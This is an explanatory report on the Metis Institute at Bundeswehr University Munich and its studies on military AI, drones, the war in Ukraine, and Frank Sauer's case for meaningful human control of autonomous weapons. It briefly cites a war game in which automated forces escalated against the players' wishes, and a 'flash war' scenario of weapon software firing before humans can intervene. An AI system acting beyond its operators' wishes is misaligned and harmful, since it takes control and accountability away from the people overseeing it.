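# The Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight at Bundeswehr University Munich

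## What is the Metis Institute, and who runs and pays for it?

Bundeswehr University Munich is one of two universities where the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, gives its officers an academic education. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Universität der Bundeswehr München*, the university dates from 1973, also admits some civilians, and teaches and conducts research independently.

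The Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight is a small institute at Bundeswehr University Munich. Its staff study international politics and advise the Policy Department of the German Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg). They also publish short, free papers on security policy, called the Metis Studies, and hold workshops with officials and academics from Germany and abroad. The institute is named after the Greek goddess of prudence and wise counsel.

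Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to prepare decisions, rather than the prediction of one. BAKS, the German government's Federal Academy for Security Policy, offers a seminar on foresight methods and acknowledges in the announcement that nobody can forecast the future in detail. Frank Sauer, head of research at the Metis Institute, explains the work in *Science-Fiction und Vorausschau* (2019), the institute's study of what planners can learn from science fiction. Analysts use trend and scenario analyses to question current assumptions, weigh opportunities and risks before a decision is due, and identify what still needs research. Sauer is wary of simply extending trends. He notes that people expected nuclear-powered cars in the 1960s, and in the 1970s expected cities to empty as everyone moved to the country.

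### Founding and money

The institute was operating by early 2018. It published its first study that February, and its *Dr. Konstantinos Tsetsos* page lists him as head of foresight since 2018. Exactly when and how the institute was founded is less clear. Its home page gives no date, and there seems to be no public founding notice, contract or government answer to a parliamentary question that gives one.

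The Metis Institute's *Events* page lists the fifth meeting of a "Strategy and Foresight Network" in 2018, on extremism and terrorism, and the ninth in 2019, on climate change. At that pace, the first meeting probably took place around 2017. The network could be older than the institute, though, so this doesn't establish when the institute was founded.

Even less information is available about the institute's funding. It appears to publish neither a budget nor the term of any contract, and on its home page it describes the BMVg as the recipient of its advice without stating who pays for it. The ministry very likely pays, since the institute is building its network of partners for a ministry unit, Pol II 1, and the BMVg co-hosts its workshops abroad. The university's own funds also come from the federal defence budget, so the money has the same origin whether the ministry pays for advice under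 a contract or the university funds the institute as part of its ordinary business. The difference matters because a ministry that dislikes the advice can let a contract lapse more easily than it can end permanent university posts.

### The people

The director, Carlo Masala, is a political scientist. According to the Bundesbank's CV of him, *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala*, he joined the NATO Defense College in Rome in 2004, became deputy director of its research division and took up his chair in Munich on 1 July 2007. He also directs the university's Center for Intelligence and Security Studies and leads a competence centre for early warning of crises. He has sat on the academic advisory board of BAKS and served as a standing expert on the German parliament's commission of inquiry into the Afghanistan deployment.

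According to ICRAC's *Frank Sauer*, Sauer works on technology and security, especially nuclear weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence and robotics. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is an association of academics who want limits on military robots. Sauer wrote a book about why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and has published on armed drones since 2012.

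Tsetsos took his doctorate at the same university in 2014 with a thesis on how wars between unequal opponents end. His subjects include maritime security, political risk and scenario analysis. He and Masala had already worked for some time with NATO's transformation command, which prepares the alliance for future wars, when the university announced a formal agreement with the command in *Strategic Foresight*. The agreement covers joint research on foresight and the early detection of crises, but the Munich partner is Masala's intelligence centre, not the Metis Institute. Because the same few people work in several neighbouring bodies, it is easy to credit the institute with the others' work.

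Elvira Rosert, head of strategy, joined later than the other three leaders, all men, who are the only ones listed on an earlier version of the Metis Institute home page. Before that, she had been a professor of international relations for nine years, most recently in Hamburg and in visiting posts in Dresden and Berlin. The Metis Institute's *Dr. Elvira Rosert* page lists her fields as the United Nations, the law of armed conflict, arms control and global health law. She has advised the Foreign Office and the BMVg on arms control. In 2022 she and Sauer won the Bernard Brodie prize for an article on the regulation of autonomous weapons. Two of the institute's four leaders therefore specialise in regulating autonomous weapons, a high proportion for a general security policy institute.

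The number of staff below the leaders is uncertain, but a handful of researchers is a fair guess. The earlier home page listed a research team of four alongside the three leaders of the time, while the current one lists no research team. The current list can't be complete, since at least one study from 2024 has a co-author, Julian Werner, who appears on neither version.

### Network and events

Apart from its papers, much of the institute's visible activity consists of meetings. It held events at the Munich Security Conference, the yearly gathering of defence politicians and officials, in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. One was a public conversation with a newly appointed German defence minister. In July 2022 it ran a workshop on the EU, NATO and Germany's national security strategy.

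More recently, the institute has also worked with partners abroad. Its *Network* page describes the Metis Strategic Foresight Network as a platform for experts from Germany and partner countries, with workshops, scenario projects and policy consultations. Metis held the first numbered workshop in Athens in February 2025, jointly with the BMVg, the University of Plymouth and the British defence ministry. Metis's programme, *Challenges to the rule-based international order* (2025), lists speakers from the Greek defence ministry, NATO's maritime command and universities in India and Saudi Arabia, and a Metis talk on AI and drones. On the second day, staff of the arms company BAE Systems were to run an exercise on war in space, in which three groups would work on a crisis over Taiwan, Russian moves in the Arctic and Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

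A second workshop followed in Brazil in December 2025, with the German Aerospace Center and the Brazilian Naval War College (Metis Institute, *Great power strategies, regional dynamics and maritime security thematic symposium*, 2025). The network met in Athens again in February 2026. The programme for that meeting included a BMVg speaker on the Arctic and a Metis talk on humanoid robots in conflict (Metis Institute, *Challenges to the rule-based international order*, 2026). Its stated aims included policy recommendations and material for war games. The BMVg is therefore a co-organiser and participant as well as a client.

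### What a Metis Study is

A Metis Study is a short, numbered paper for people who make or carry out policy. Recent ones are seven to nine pages long, including pictures. The institute had published nine studies by November 2018 and has since slowed to about one every three months. It had reached No. 48 by April 2026.

For years each Metis study opened with a notice on how to read it. *Zeitenwende* (2022), a study of Germany's change of defence policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, lists its sources there as scholarly literature, reports, press articles and interviews with academics, think tank analysts and policy-makers. The notice states that "References are omitted" and that readers can email the author with questions about a source. It also states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the Bundeswehr, the Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) or the university.

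The notice seems to have been dropped since, as it doesn't appear in the text of No. 40 (2024) or No. 47 (2026). The papers still mostly leave out references. No. 40 cites two academic articles under a table, and otherwise its footnotes refer to earlier Metis Studies. The papers' Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share them with credit, but not sell them or circulate altered versions.

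The lack of references suits busy officials, who are unlikely to follow them up. But it means other readers can't tell whether a claim about a Russian drone is based on a technical report, a newspaper or a conversation in the ministry.

Weapons technology takes up less of the series than Sauer's reputation might suggest. The Metis Institute's *List of Publications* for him contains 19 of the 48 studies. Eight of those deal with technology in a broad sense, including digitisation, quantum technology and space, and only three have titles about AI, robots or uncrewed systems. The rest cover subjects such as food and water shortages, global health, Islamic State propaganda and what a Biden presidency might mean for security policy. One is a short story about climate change. Because Sauer is the technology specialist, the share of technology studies across the whole series is probably lower. Masala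 wrote about Bundeswehr readiness, and other studies cover deterrence, hybrid threats and climate scenarios for Germany.

Some of the Metis Institute's subjects are far removed from weapons. In *Geoengineering-Governance* (2026), Sauer contrasts two problems from game theory. When it comes to cutting emissions, each state is tempted to do too little and rely on the cuts of others. With some methods of engineering the climate, the danger is that a single state or company might do more than everyone else wants.

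The institute also writes for the government outside the series. In 2025 Sauer and Tsetsos worked with outside experts and Germany's foreign intelligence service to produce a national climate risk estimate for the BMVg and the Foreign Office.

### Terms for the weapons debate

The studies on military technology use several similar-sounding terms. Weapon autonomy means handing functions in an attack, above all selecting and engaging targets, from a human to a machine. The debate is about drones that pick out a tank and dive at it without a person choosing the target, rather than drones that automatically fly home when the battery is low. The United Nations term for autonomous weapons is lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. It has no legally binding definition, although diplomats have discussed LAWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that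 restricts particular kinds of arms.

Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve each individual use of force. Meaningful human control requires that people understand, direct and answer for a use of force, whether or not they approve each shot. A person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. In the Metis Institute's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), a study of AI in armed forces, Sauer and Werner imagine a person under time pressure who approves one machine-generated target after another, every few seconds or minutes, and no longer understands the reasons for any of them.

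### How independent is it?

The institute writes primarily for the BMVg, which very likely funds it, and it writes about the ministry's own business. This is a reason to give its criticism of the ministry more weight than its praise.

The German constitution's guarantee of freedom of research helps protect the institute's independence. Masala had held his chair for more than ten years when the first study appeared, so his position doesn't depend on the ministry liking a paper, though public sources don't show whether the same is true of his colleagues. The disclaimer, while it lasted, let authors write what they thought without the ministry having to answer for it. The studies are also published freely, so outsiders can challenge the results.

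The Metis Institute's *Fight Tonight* (2026) is the best evidence that the authors use this freedom. In it, Masala asks what the Bundeswehr would lack if it had to fight tomorrow. He writes that the army does not train enough for drone warfare and has limited ability to move and supply large units. The ministry is working towards 2029, and Masala grants that the forces might be fit for war by about then, but he doesn't expect them to have all the equipment they need until the early 2030s.

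The criticism is still friendly. The title and basic idea of *Fight Tonight* come from the head of the army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who has pressed the same point since he took office, and Masala approves of the purchase of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target. The study is good evidence that the institute's director can publicly criticize the state of the forces, but it doesn't show whether the institute would publish a paper against something the ministry badly wanted.

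There is also no public account of who chooses the subjects, whether officials see drafts, or how many papers stay inside the ministry. The missing references make this worse, because Metis interviews ministry staff, among others, for its papers. In principle, an official could read a colleague's opinion in a Metis Study, published under the university's name, and neither the official nor anyone else could tell that it came from the ministry.

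Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the Metis Institute, and its small size may be the whole explanation. A far larger centre at the same university, dtec.bw, has had one. The BMVg set up dtec.bw in August 2020 for digital and technology research, and the two Bundeswehr universities run it together. The German government's advisory council on science, the Wissenschaftsrat (2023), examined the centre, adopted its assessment in July 2023 and published it with an account of how the centre came about.

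## What do its studies say about military AI, drones and the war in Ukraine?

Frank Sauer wrote or co-wrote the main Metis Studies on weapons technology. They read like a single argument that he adjusted as the war in Ukraine went on. In 2018 he worried mainly that machines might kill without human control. By 2024 he also worried that the Bundeswehr would discuss AI for years without trying it out. In 2018, 2022 and 2024 he asked for an official German document on how the armed forces may use weapon autonomy.

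### Before the invasion

Sauer's *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018), No. 1 in the Metis Institute's series, is organised around the targeting cycle, in which a force finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it for attack, engages it and assesses the result. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon does all of this by itself. Some weapons could already do so within narrow limits. The Patriot air defence system can fire at incoming missiles without human intervention, and Israel's Harpy circles over an area and attacks radars. Sauer was more concerned with mobile weapons that would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings.

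Sauer could see why armed forces wanted autonomous weapons. One soldier could direct a swarm. A weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the link, and it doesn't have to wait for commands. Supporters also hoped that faster, more precise weapons would spare civilians. Sauer doubted this, because telling a fighter from a civilian depends on context and hardly any engineers believed a machine could do it.

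He also worried about the speed of autonomous weapons. Trading programs on financial markets sometimes react to each other in unintended ways and cause a "flash crash". Two sides' autonomous weapons might react to each other in a similar way, and the resulting "flash war" could escalate before anyone had time to step in.

He advised using autonomy for tasks such as navigation and target recognition, but keeping the selection and engagement of targets under meaningful human control. He made an exception for narrowly defined defensive systems. He also proposed research into how far machines can support a human decision before human control is no longer meaningful, a problem he returned to six years later.

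The Metis Institute's *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020), No. 20, discusses why autonomous weapons are hard to inspect. Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted things such as missiles or mines. Sauer points out that they can easily count twenty uncrewed vehicles but can't see from the outside whether the vehicles can fight as a swarm, because the difference between remote control and autonomy may be a single click in a menu.

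Brain-computer interfaces raise a similar problem, because an inspector can't see how a soldier controls a weapon. The interfaces might also let brain activity trigger the weapon before the soldier has made a fully conscious decision. Hypersonic glide vehicles can manoeuvre at very high speed, and an enemy can't tell for some time where one is heading or whether it carries a nuclear warhead. But other states could easily verify a ban on testing them.

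For the two software-based technologies, Sauer recommends rules on how states behave rather than limits on hardware. He also wants inspectors to use new technology, including image recognition and commercial satellites that photograph every place on earth up to twice a day.

Sauer later found a good example in Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition used in the war in Ukraine. He and Julian Werner report in the Metis Institute's *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024) that a software update enabled it to select and engage targets automatically. Counting Lancets would not have revealed this change, because the update did not alter their number.

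### A short story about drones

*Uncrewed systems* (No. 28) was the Metis Institute's first long discussion of drones in Ukraine. It is dated June 2022, although its AI-generated pictures date from August. Sauer describes both sides using loitering munitions, as well as cheap commercial quadcopters to scout and find targets for artillery.

Germany had flown unarmed reconnaissance drones since 1990 but had twice failed to develop loitering munitions. It gave up the Taifun project in 2007, partly because the technology of the time could not detect targets automatically, and stopped a second project in 2016. Sauer wanted Germany to try again. He also warned of "death by a thousand drones" if the Bundeswehr did not close its gap in defence against drones at short range.

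The middle of the study is a short story, "In the Drone Forest", set during an exercise in the near future. Major Erkan Güler leads an experimental German unit and is working with a Finnish officer, Miika Kangaste. Güler's armoured vehicle has strange plastic bumps on it. The week before, his side intercepted three reconnaissance drones. Specialists took apart the drones' hardware and software, then printed the bumps overnight to confuse their image recognition.

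The trick uses a weakness that Sauer had described in 2018. Image recognition software learns to link patterns with labels, and a shape that a person would ignore can cause it to pick the wrong label. Güler doesn't know how the enemy drones now classify his vehicles, only that they no longer recognise them. If the disguise fails, the crew can jam a drone or shoot it down with a laser or airburst ammunition. The soldiers hardly use their radios, because transmissions would reveal their position, and small relay drones in the trees pass on data by laser.

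Then two four-legged robots find the enemy's artillery. The command system suggests suitable weapons, and Güler checks each target and confirms the attack. 34 seconds later, four simulated howitzers open fire while six loitering munitions head for their targets. Güler is careful partly because of an earlier incident near the Senkaku Islands, in which a software error sent a swarm of American drones into battle with Chinese patrol boats. That incident is a fictional version of the "flash war" of 2018, and in the story it leads to a UN agreement on weapon autonomy.

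Sauer had argued for using fiction this way in the Metis Institute's 2019 study of science fiction. Planners sometimes miss a danger because nobody in the security services can imagine it. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though Tom Clancy had put an airliner attack on the US Capitol into a 1994 novel. Fiction lets people think through such events safely. It can also help bring a future about, as when *Star Trek* inspired the flip phone. Sauer admits that science fiction has probably been wrong far more often than right, and that people later regard only the visions that came true as predictions.

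"In the Drone Forest" describes a future that Sauer wants to help bring about, in which Germany buys drones, keeps people in control of them and promotes arms control at the same time. The story is weak evidence that these aims are compatible, because its author decides what goes wrong. The character Güler has a time advantage and knows the ground, so he can check every target. Human control is hardest to keep when an officer is under fire and might have to choose between checking the targets and shooting first.

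Sauer recommends faster trials, including of mundane technology such as self-driving trucks in supply convoys. He also calls for a published doctrine on weapon autonomy and better ways to verify that states comply with arms control agreements.

### The wider lessons of the invasion

In November 2022 Sauer turned to German defence policy as a whole in the Metis Institute's study of the *Zeitenwende*, the "turning point" that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had proclaimed after the invasion. The study barely covers drones. Sauer expected Russia to remain a threat with or without Vladimir Putin, and wanted to make European defence "Trump-proof", meaning less dependent on the United States. He expected arms control with Russia to stall for a long time but insisted that Germany keep the option open.

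Much of the study is about bureaucracy. Sauer advises the BMVg to test equipment with industry before formal procurement begins, cut layers of approval and stop letting honest mistakes end careers. In the story, soldiers of every rank in Güler's unit already discuss what went wrong. Sauer also warns the Bundeswehr not to forget what it learned in Afghanistan, because another stabilisation mission will come.

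### AI in an infantry operation

By 2024, Sauer and Werner thought the debate about military AI had become too narrow, because people mostly argued about weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and paid less attention to logistics, maintenance or planning. To show what else AI could do, the Metis Institute's 2024 study follows an imagined infantry operation by the army's Rapid Response Forces Division through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

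The American fighter pilot John Boyd developed the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to describe how people fight. They take in a situation, make sense of it, decide what to do and do it, then start again because the situation has changed. A force that gets through the loop faster than its enemy can act before the enemy has finished reacting.

In the observe stage, drones fly along planned routes. Software combines their images with data from radios, helmet cameras, service smartphones and satellites, and feeds the result into the command system. Sauer and Werner mention no specific human decision at this stage, though presumably a person planned the routes.

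Next, the soldiers orient themselves using 3D models of terrain, streets and buildings, which software makes from the images. These replace models built from sand or cardboard. Soldiers can ask aloud for a covered approach or a landing zone. The software also sorts what the drones have found and ranks it for attack. People decide what to ask, and those who used to process the data can do other work.

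Software can suggest several courses of action, simulate how each might end and compare them with the known limits and risks. This could help a commander notice that a favourite plan is a bad one. The commander still makes the decision and has to lead the soldiers who carry out the plan.

In the act stage, the software drafts the order, illustrates it and sends it to the units below, where AI helps staff break it into smaller tasks. Soldiers can get weather or terrain data without going through headquarters. The soldiers do the fighting, and Sauer and Werner don't describe a machine firing at anything.

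They discuss weapons separately, using two creatures from Greek mythology to describe teams of people and machines. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body. In a centaur team, a loitering munition might help find a target, but a person who knows the situation examines the target and decides whether to attack. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. In a minotaur team, the machine in effect decides and the person goes along with it. Their example is an overloaded person who approves one machine-generated target after another.

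Sauer and Werner's remedy is meaningful human control, which for them includes being able to predict what the system will do and to step in at any time. They stress that this doesn't mean steering every weapon by remote control.

The two halves of the study do not fit together well. In Sauer and Werner's table comparing the two kinds of team, the centaur's machine collects, merges and presents data, while the minotaur's machine also prioritises it. Yet in their ideal operation, software ranks the targets. Even if the commander is free to change the order, one who has time for only the first few targets on the list has already left part of the decision to the machine. Sauer and Werner offer no test for when this has gone too far, so the research question of 2018 is still open.

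They also use "AI" for very different things, from voice control to the software that ranks targets. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which uses the military as its main example, argues for naming the exact system, because a criticism of one type doesn't always apply to another. Target software could kill people by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier, whereas a voice-controlled map that misunderstands a question is a nuisance. Sauer had been more careful in 2018, when he called "AI" an unhelpful term and mostly avoided it.

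Sauer and Werner give two reasons for leaving decisions to commanders. The first is that machines are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but combat often produces unfamiliar situations with little data. This reason is weaker now because AI has become far more capable since April 2024. The second, which doesn't depend on how well a machine reasons, is that it can't answer for the legal and ethical consequences of an attack.

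They mainly recommend experimenting, because they doubt that anyone can work out at a desk which uses of AI are useful, acceptable to soldiers and responsible. They add that troops may refuse to use something that looked good in a presentation, and mention unnamed surveys in which American soldiers were more sceptical of weapon autonomy than the general public. They also want better computer infrastructure, faster procurement and training against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too easily.

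Two years later, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, made similar demands. Its *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, published in March 2026, calls for quicker decisions, more tolerance of errors and changes to procurement. So the obstacles that Sauer and Werner described had probably not gone away.

Sauer's *Humanoid robots* (No. 43, July 2025) examines how such robots might affect two of the Bundeswehr's difficulties, finding more people and keeping up with technology. It covers the state of the technology, who is developing it and several ways military use could evolve.

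### How the expectations held up

Sauer was right in 2022 that cheap, expendable drones would matter, but he did not predict in No. 28 how many there would be. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones (steered by a pilot through an onboard camera) a year, about 900 times as many. Matlack and Gill (2026), writing for LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, expected Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026. This scale suggests that armies now use up drones like ammunition. Güler's attack, by comparison, needs only six loitering munitions.

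The real Bundeswehr is still some way from the one in the story. In the Metis Institute's 2026 study of readiness, Carlo Masala wants soldiers throughout the army, not just special forces, to train with small drones and anti-drone ammunition. He doesn't expect large numbers of new anti-aircraft gun tanks before the early 2030s. Until then, he suggests buying equipment already on the market, such as interceptor drones and light vehicles that carry both these drones and machine guns. He would also prioritize cheap, precise, disposable weapons over large, expensive ones. The loitering munitions that Sauer asked for in 2022 are on order.

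In Sauer's story, specialists examined a captured drone and had a countermeasure ready within about a week. Masala's study also discusses the analysis of captured equipment. Germany holds a good deal of it from Russia, but the technical centre that examines the weapons and ammunition also has other work to do. Masala wants to give this analysis higher priority, perhaps at the Bundeswehr's new innovation centre near Erding.

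The institute's view of Russia has changed as well. In November 2022 Sauer described Russia's conventional forces as severely decimated and left open whether mobilisation could restore them. Masala now thinks the Russians have learned a lot, though mainly in effective drone units such as Rubikon.

The early studies may have been most useful on jamming. Sauer wrote in 2018 that autonomy would free weapons from vulnerable radio links, and the Lancet is an example, since jamming its link no longer helps once the drone can finish its attack alone. Sauer and Werner call it "invulnerable to jamming" on its final approach. That may be true of the radio link, but it doesn't make the drone impossible to stop, and they warn that very simple means might mislead an expensive automated targeting system. Jamming is also still useful, since Masala ranks electronic warfare directly after ammunition and spare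 parts on his list of things to buy.

Pilots still matter even with automatic guidance. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. The figure suits their argument for more drone training in Europe, and "up to" allows for much lower values. Even so, it suggests that software has not yet taken over most of the work.

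New drones and new defences keep prompting each other, which also supports the call for experiments. In *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, an analysis from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, Capaul suggests that Western forces build up capacity early and improve it step by step rather than try to skip stages. This fits the 2024 study better than the story, whose robots navigate with quantum sensors.

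Sauer has continued to write about the changing character of war outside the Metis Studies series. The institute's list of his publications includes a November 2025 magazine article on war at a distance, a 2026 journal article on the lethality of weapons and a May 2026 newspaper article titled "War has gotten faster and deadlier".

The studies offer little evidence. Sauer writes in No. 28, for example, that Iran had announced it would supply Russia with over a thousand drones, but gives no source. The studies also contain few numbers, and neither No. 28 nor No. 40 has figures for what a drone costs, how often it hits its target or how many a unit loses in a month.

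This matters most for the Lancet. Sauer and Werner write that NATO forces would never have accepted its automatic targeting software, and that the same is probably true of similar Ukrainian software. They may well be right, but they don't say how often either system attacks the wrong target. The Bundeswehr would need to know this before deciding whether to buy such a system.

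## How does Frank Sauer think autonomous weapons should be controlled?

Frank Sauer wants a binding international duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, though in 2016 he wanted a ban. How much a person must do would depend on the weapon and the situation, so a warship's guns could still fire automatically at incoming missiles. Since at least 2010, he has worked, mostly outside the Metis Institute, on the question of who should decide on an attack.

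Sauer published his main articles on autonomous weapons outside the institute's Metis Studies. The 2016 and 2017 articles appeared before the first study, and those from 2019 to 2021 mention his university but not the institute. The 2024 article, in the American online magazine *War on the Rocks*, is the only one he signed as the institute's head of research.

Sauer also takes part in the dispute. He joined ICRAC in 2010, a year after it was founded, and became one of its leading members. ICRAC helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. He has also been a member of and senior advisor to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a smaller expert group that studies human control.

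### Which steps does the machine perform?

Sauer takes a functional view of weapon autonomy, treating it as a property of individual steps in the targeting cycle rather than of the whole weapon. For example, a drone may navigate to its search area by itself while a person still chooses the target and fires. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, focuses on selecting and engaging targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the "critical functions".

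On this view it makes little sense to look for a separate class of weapons called LAWS, because almost any weapon could have autonomous functions. Diplomats nonetheless spent the first two or three years of the CCW talks struggling to define LAWS, and Sauer thinks some complained about the lack of a definition to justify delay. Some governments tried to keep ship defences such as Phalanx out of the debate by calling them "automatic" rather than "autonomous". Sauer used that distinction himself in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), though he admitted it was artificial, and had given it up by 2018. Engineers have not agreed on a boundary between the two words, and he now thinks the kind of target matters more.

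The functional view counts Patriot, Harpy and even some mines as autonomous weapons, although Patriot protects people. Sauer looks at the circumstances to judge whether it is acceptable for a machine to take over a step, because the fact that it has done so doesn't settle the question.

### A ship and a loitering munition

Sauer accepts that a frigate's defences may select and engage incoming anti-ship missiles without a person approving each shot, provided that the designers have restricted the system to such targets and the crew uses this mode only briefly. In this situation the crew has very little time, the open sea is uncluttered, and the missiles carry no people. The designers exercise control in advance by restricting the targets, and the crew exercises it by deciding when to switch the system on. Sauer even allows for a desperate case in which crewed aircraft join the attack and the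 ship's automatic fire endangers a pilot.

By contrast, he wants a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell that a tank fires in a city. The same criteria apply to a loitering munition that searches for vehicles. When the operator launches it, nobody knows which vehicle it will find, where, or who will be nearby. An army truck may have stopped outside a clinic, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The decision is usually not urgent either, because the munition can keep circling while the operator takes another look. So a person should examine the target and approve the attack.

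If jamming cuts the radio link, the munition must either abort the attack or complete it without an operator. Under Sauer's criteria it should probably abort, which is a military disadvantage.

nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a later teaching text that draws on his work, makes a similar contrast between incoming munitions and targets in cluttered surroundings. It also treats human control as something to work out case by case. That is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room for argument. Harpy attacks only radars, for example, yet soldiers may be operating the radar and civilians may live next door.

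### Who answers for a mistake?

Sauer's legal argument is based on the laws of war binding people, who must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In 2016 he doubted that software could soon do this or tell civilians from fighters. Nobody can court-martial a machine, and modern targeting involves so many people that there might be nobody to blame for an unlawful attack. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes the same problem. The law holds the commander who authorises the weapon responsible, but GIGA doubts that one commander can bear a responsibility spread across everyone involved.

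One reply is that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit is already to blame for releasing it. States could also make commanders liable for whatever their autonomous weapons do. This would legally close the gap, but it seems unfair to punish an officer for a software fault nobody could have foreseen. The argument is therefore stronger against unpredictable weapons than against autonomy itself.

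In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer advised opponents of these weapons not to rely too much on the danger to civilians, because better technology could one day remove it. Supporters who hope that precise machines will spare civilians also point out that machines don't panic, tire or take revenge. If they are right, concern for civilians could become a reason to use such weapons. Rosert and Sauer thought this unlikely but possible. AI has improved greatly since 2019, so their advice looks sound.

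### Human dignity

Elvira Rosert and Sauer wanted to put human dignity first instead. They argue that human dignity forbids treating anyone as a mere object. Software that selects a human target treats the person as a data point and doesn't understand what it means to take a life. Because soldiers have as much dignity as civilians, Rosert and Sauer conclude that people should always make the decision to kill, however well a machine can tell the two apart.

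Sauer draws on the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. His 2021 article also cites a 2006 ruling in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state may not use the passengers as a means of saving people on the ground. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, because the passengers were innocent and the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. But the ruling shows that under German law, dignity can outweigh the number of lives saved.

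Rosert and Sauer argue that it matters who or what kills a person, though some critics reply that it makes no difference to the dead. In their view it matters to the victim of an autonomous weapon, who dies without anyone having made a meaningful decision, and even more to the society that does the killing. They fear that the society may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has the death on their conscience. An artillery crew firing at coordinates may already never see the people it kills, but somebody still decided to fire.

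Heyns (2017), who had raised autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, considers a harder case, in which machines are clearly better than people at targeting and could save many lives. He would still reject full autonomy, because of the rights to life and dignity. Rosert and Sauer's argument leads to the same conclusion, but they don't discuss how many additional deaths would be too many to accept for the sake of dignity. They establish that the dignity argument doesn't depend on the machine being inaccurate. That leaves open whether it outweighs the lives of people whom a more accurate machine would have spared, and I expect many civilians in a war zone would answer that differently.

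They also chose dignity for a tactical reason. Most people react to killer robots with moral revulsion rather than legal analysis. In a 2018 YouGov poll, 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. This makes dignity a good campaign theme, whatever its philosophical merits.

### Escalation at machine speed

The security argument applies even to weapons that never target a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist in Dortmund and, like Sauer, a member of ICRAC.

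They expected the weapons to spread easily, because autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and much of the hardware is civilian. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. A crude autonomous weapon would be within reach of any country already developing armed drones, and perhaps of terrorist groups.

Altmann and Sauer warn that autonomous weapons could set off what Sauer later called a "flash war" in a crisis. When two swarms are close together and each side fears that the other will strike first, the software must respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. If one swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires, the other could fire back before anyone can check. The two sides can't test together in peacetime how their swarms would interact. Altmann and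 Sauer compare this with two booksellers' pricing programs that reacted to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. One seller intervened before anyone bought the book. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but no authority can halt fighting between hostile states.

During the Cold War's false alarms, people had time to think because missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Sauer's favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Sauer places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which took place some weeks later. He also cites a RAND war game in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the machines escalated against the players' wishes.

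The analogies and the war game are suggestive, but they can't show how likely such an accident is. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons, because this kind of escalation requires two swarms reacting to each other.

The most difficult objection is that a country that keeps people in control of its weapons could lose to an adversary that doesn't. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. In International Reports' interview *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out of control*, Sauer accepts that this is a real dilemma, but replies that each country's fear of falling behind adds to a shared danger, and that rivals have limited such dangers before, most notably with nuclear weapons. Limits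 would benefit the leading powers too, because the technology spreads too fast for any of them to keep a monopoly.

Verification is the weak point of this reply. Altmann and Sauer suggest that each weapon keep secure records of its sensor data and the commands it receives. If one state suspected another of letting machines decide, it could demand these records. The records might expose a violation afterwards, but they would not reassure a general who fears losing the war that day. Sauer concedes in the interview that he doesn't know whether verification will work.

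### Writing human control into law

In the 2021 article Sauer calls regulation through the CCW difficult, imperative and feasible. It is difficult partly because autonomous weapons are hard to define and count, and partly because states expect so much from them. Few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, and armies could find partial substitutes for landmines and cluster munitions, but weapon autonomy promises advantages in nearly every kind of fighting. Regulation is imperative mainly because of the dangers of escalation and the violation of human dignity.

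Sauer argues that states could regulate autonomous weapons in three steps. They would first agree on the functional view and on a general duty of human control. They would then study particular weapons and situations together, and finally work out different requirements for different cases. These requirements could cover the design of an operator's screen as well as the procedures for using the weapon. Sauer is much less sure that states will write such rules. He expected the CCW to produce at most non-binding rules and thought the talks might collapse.

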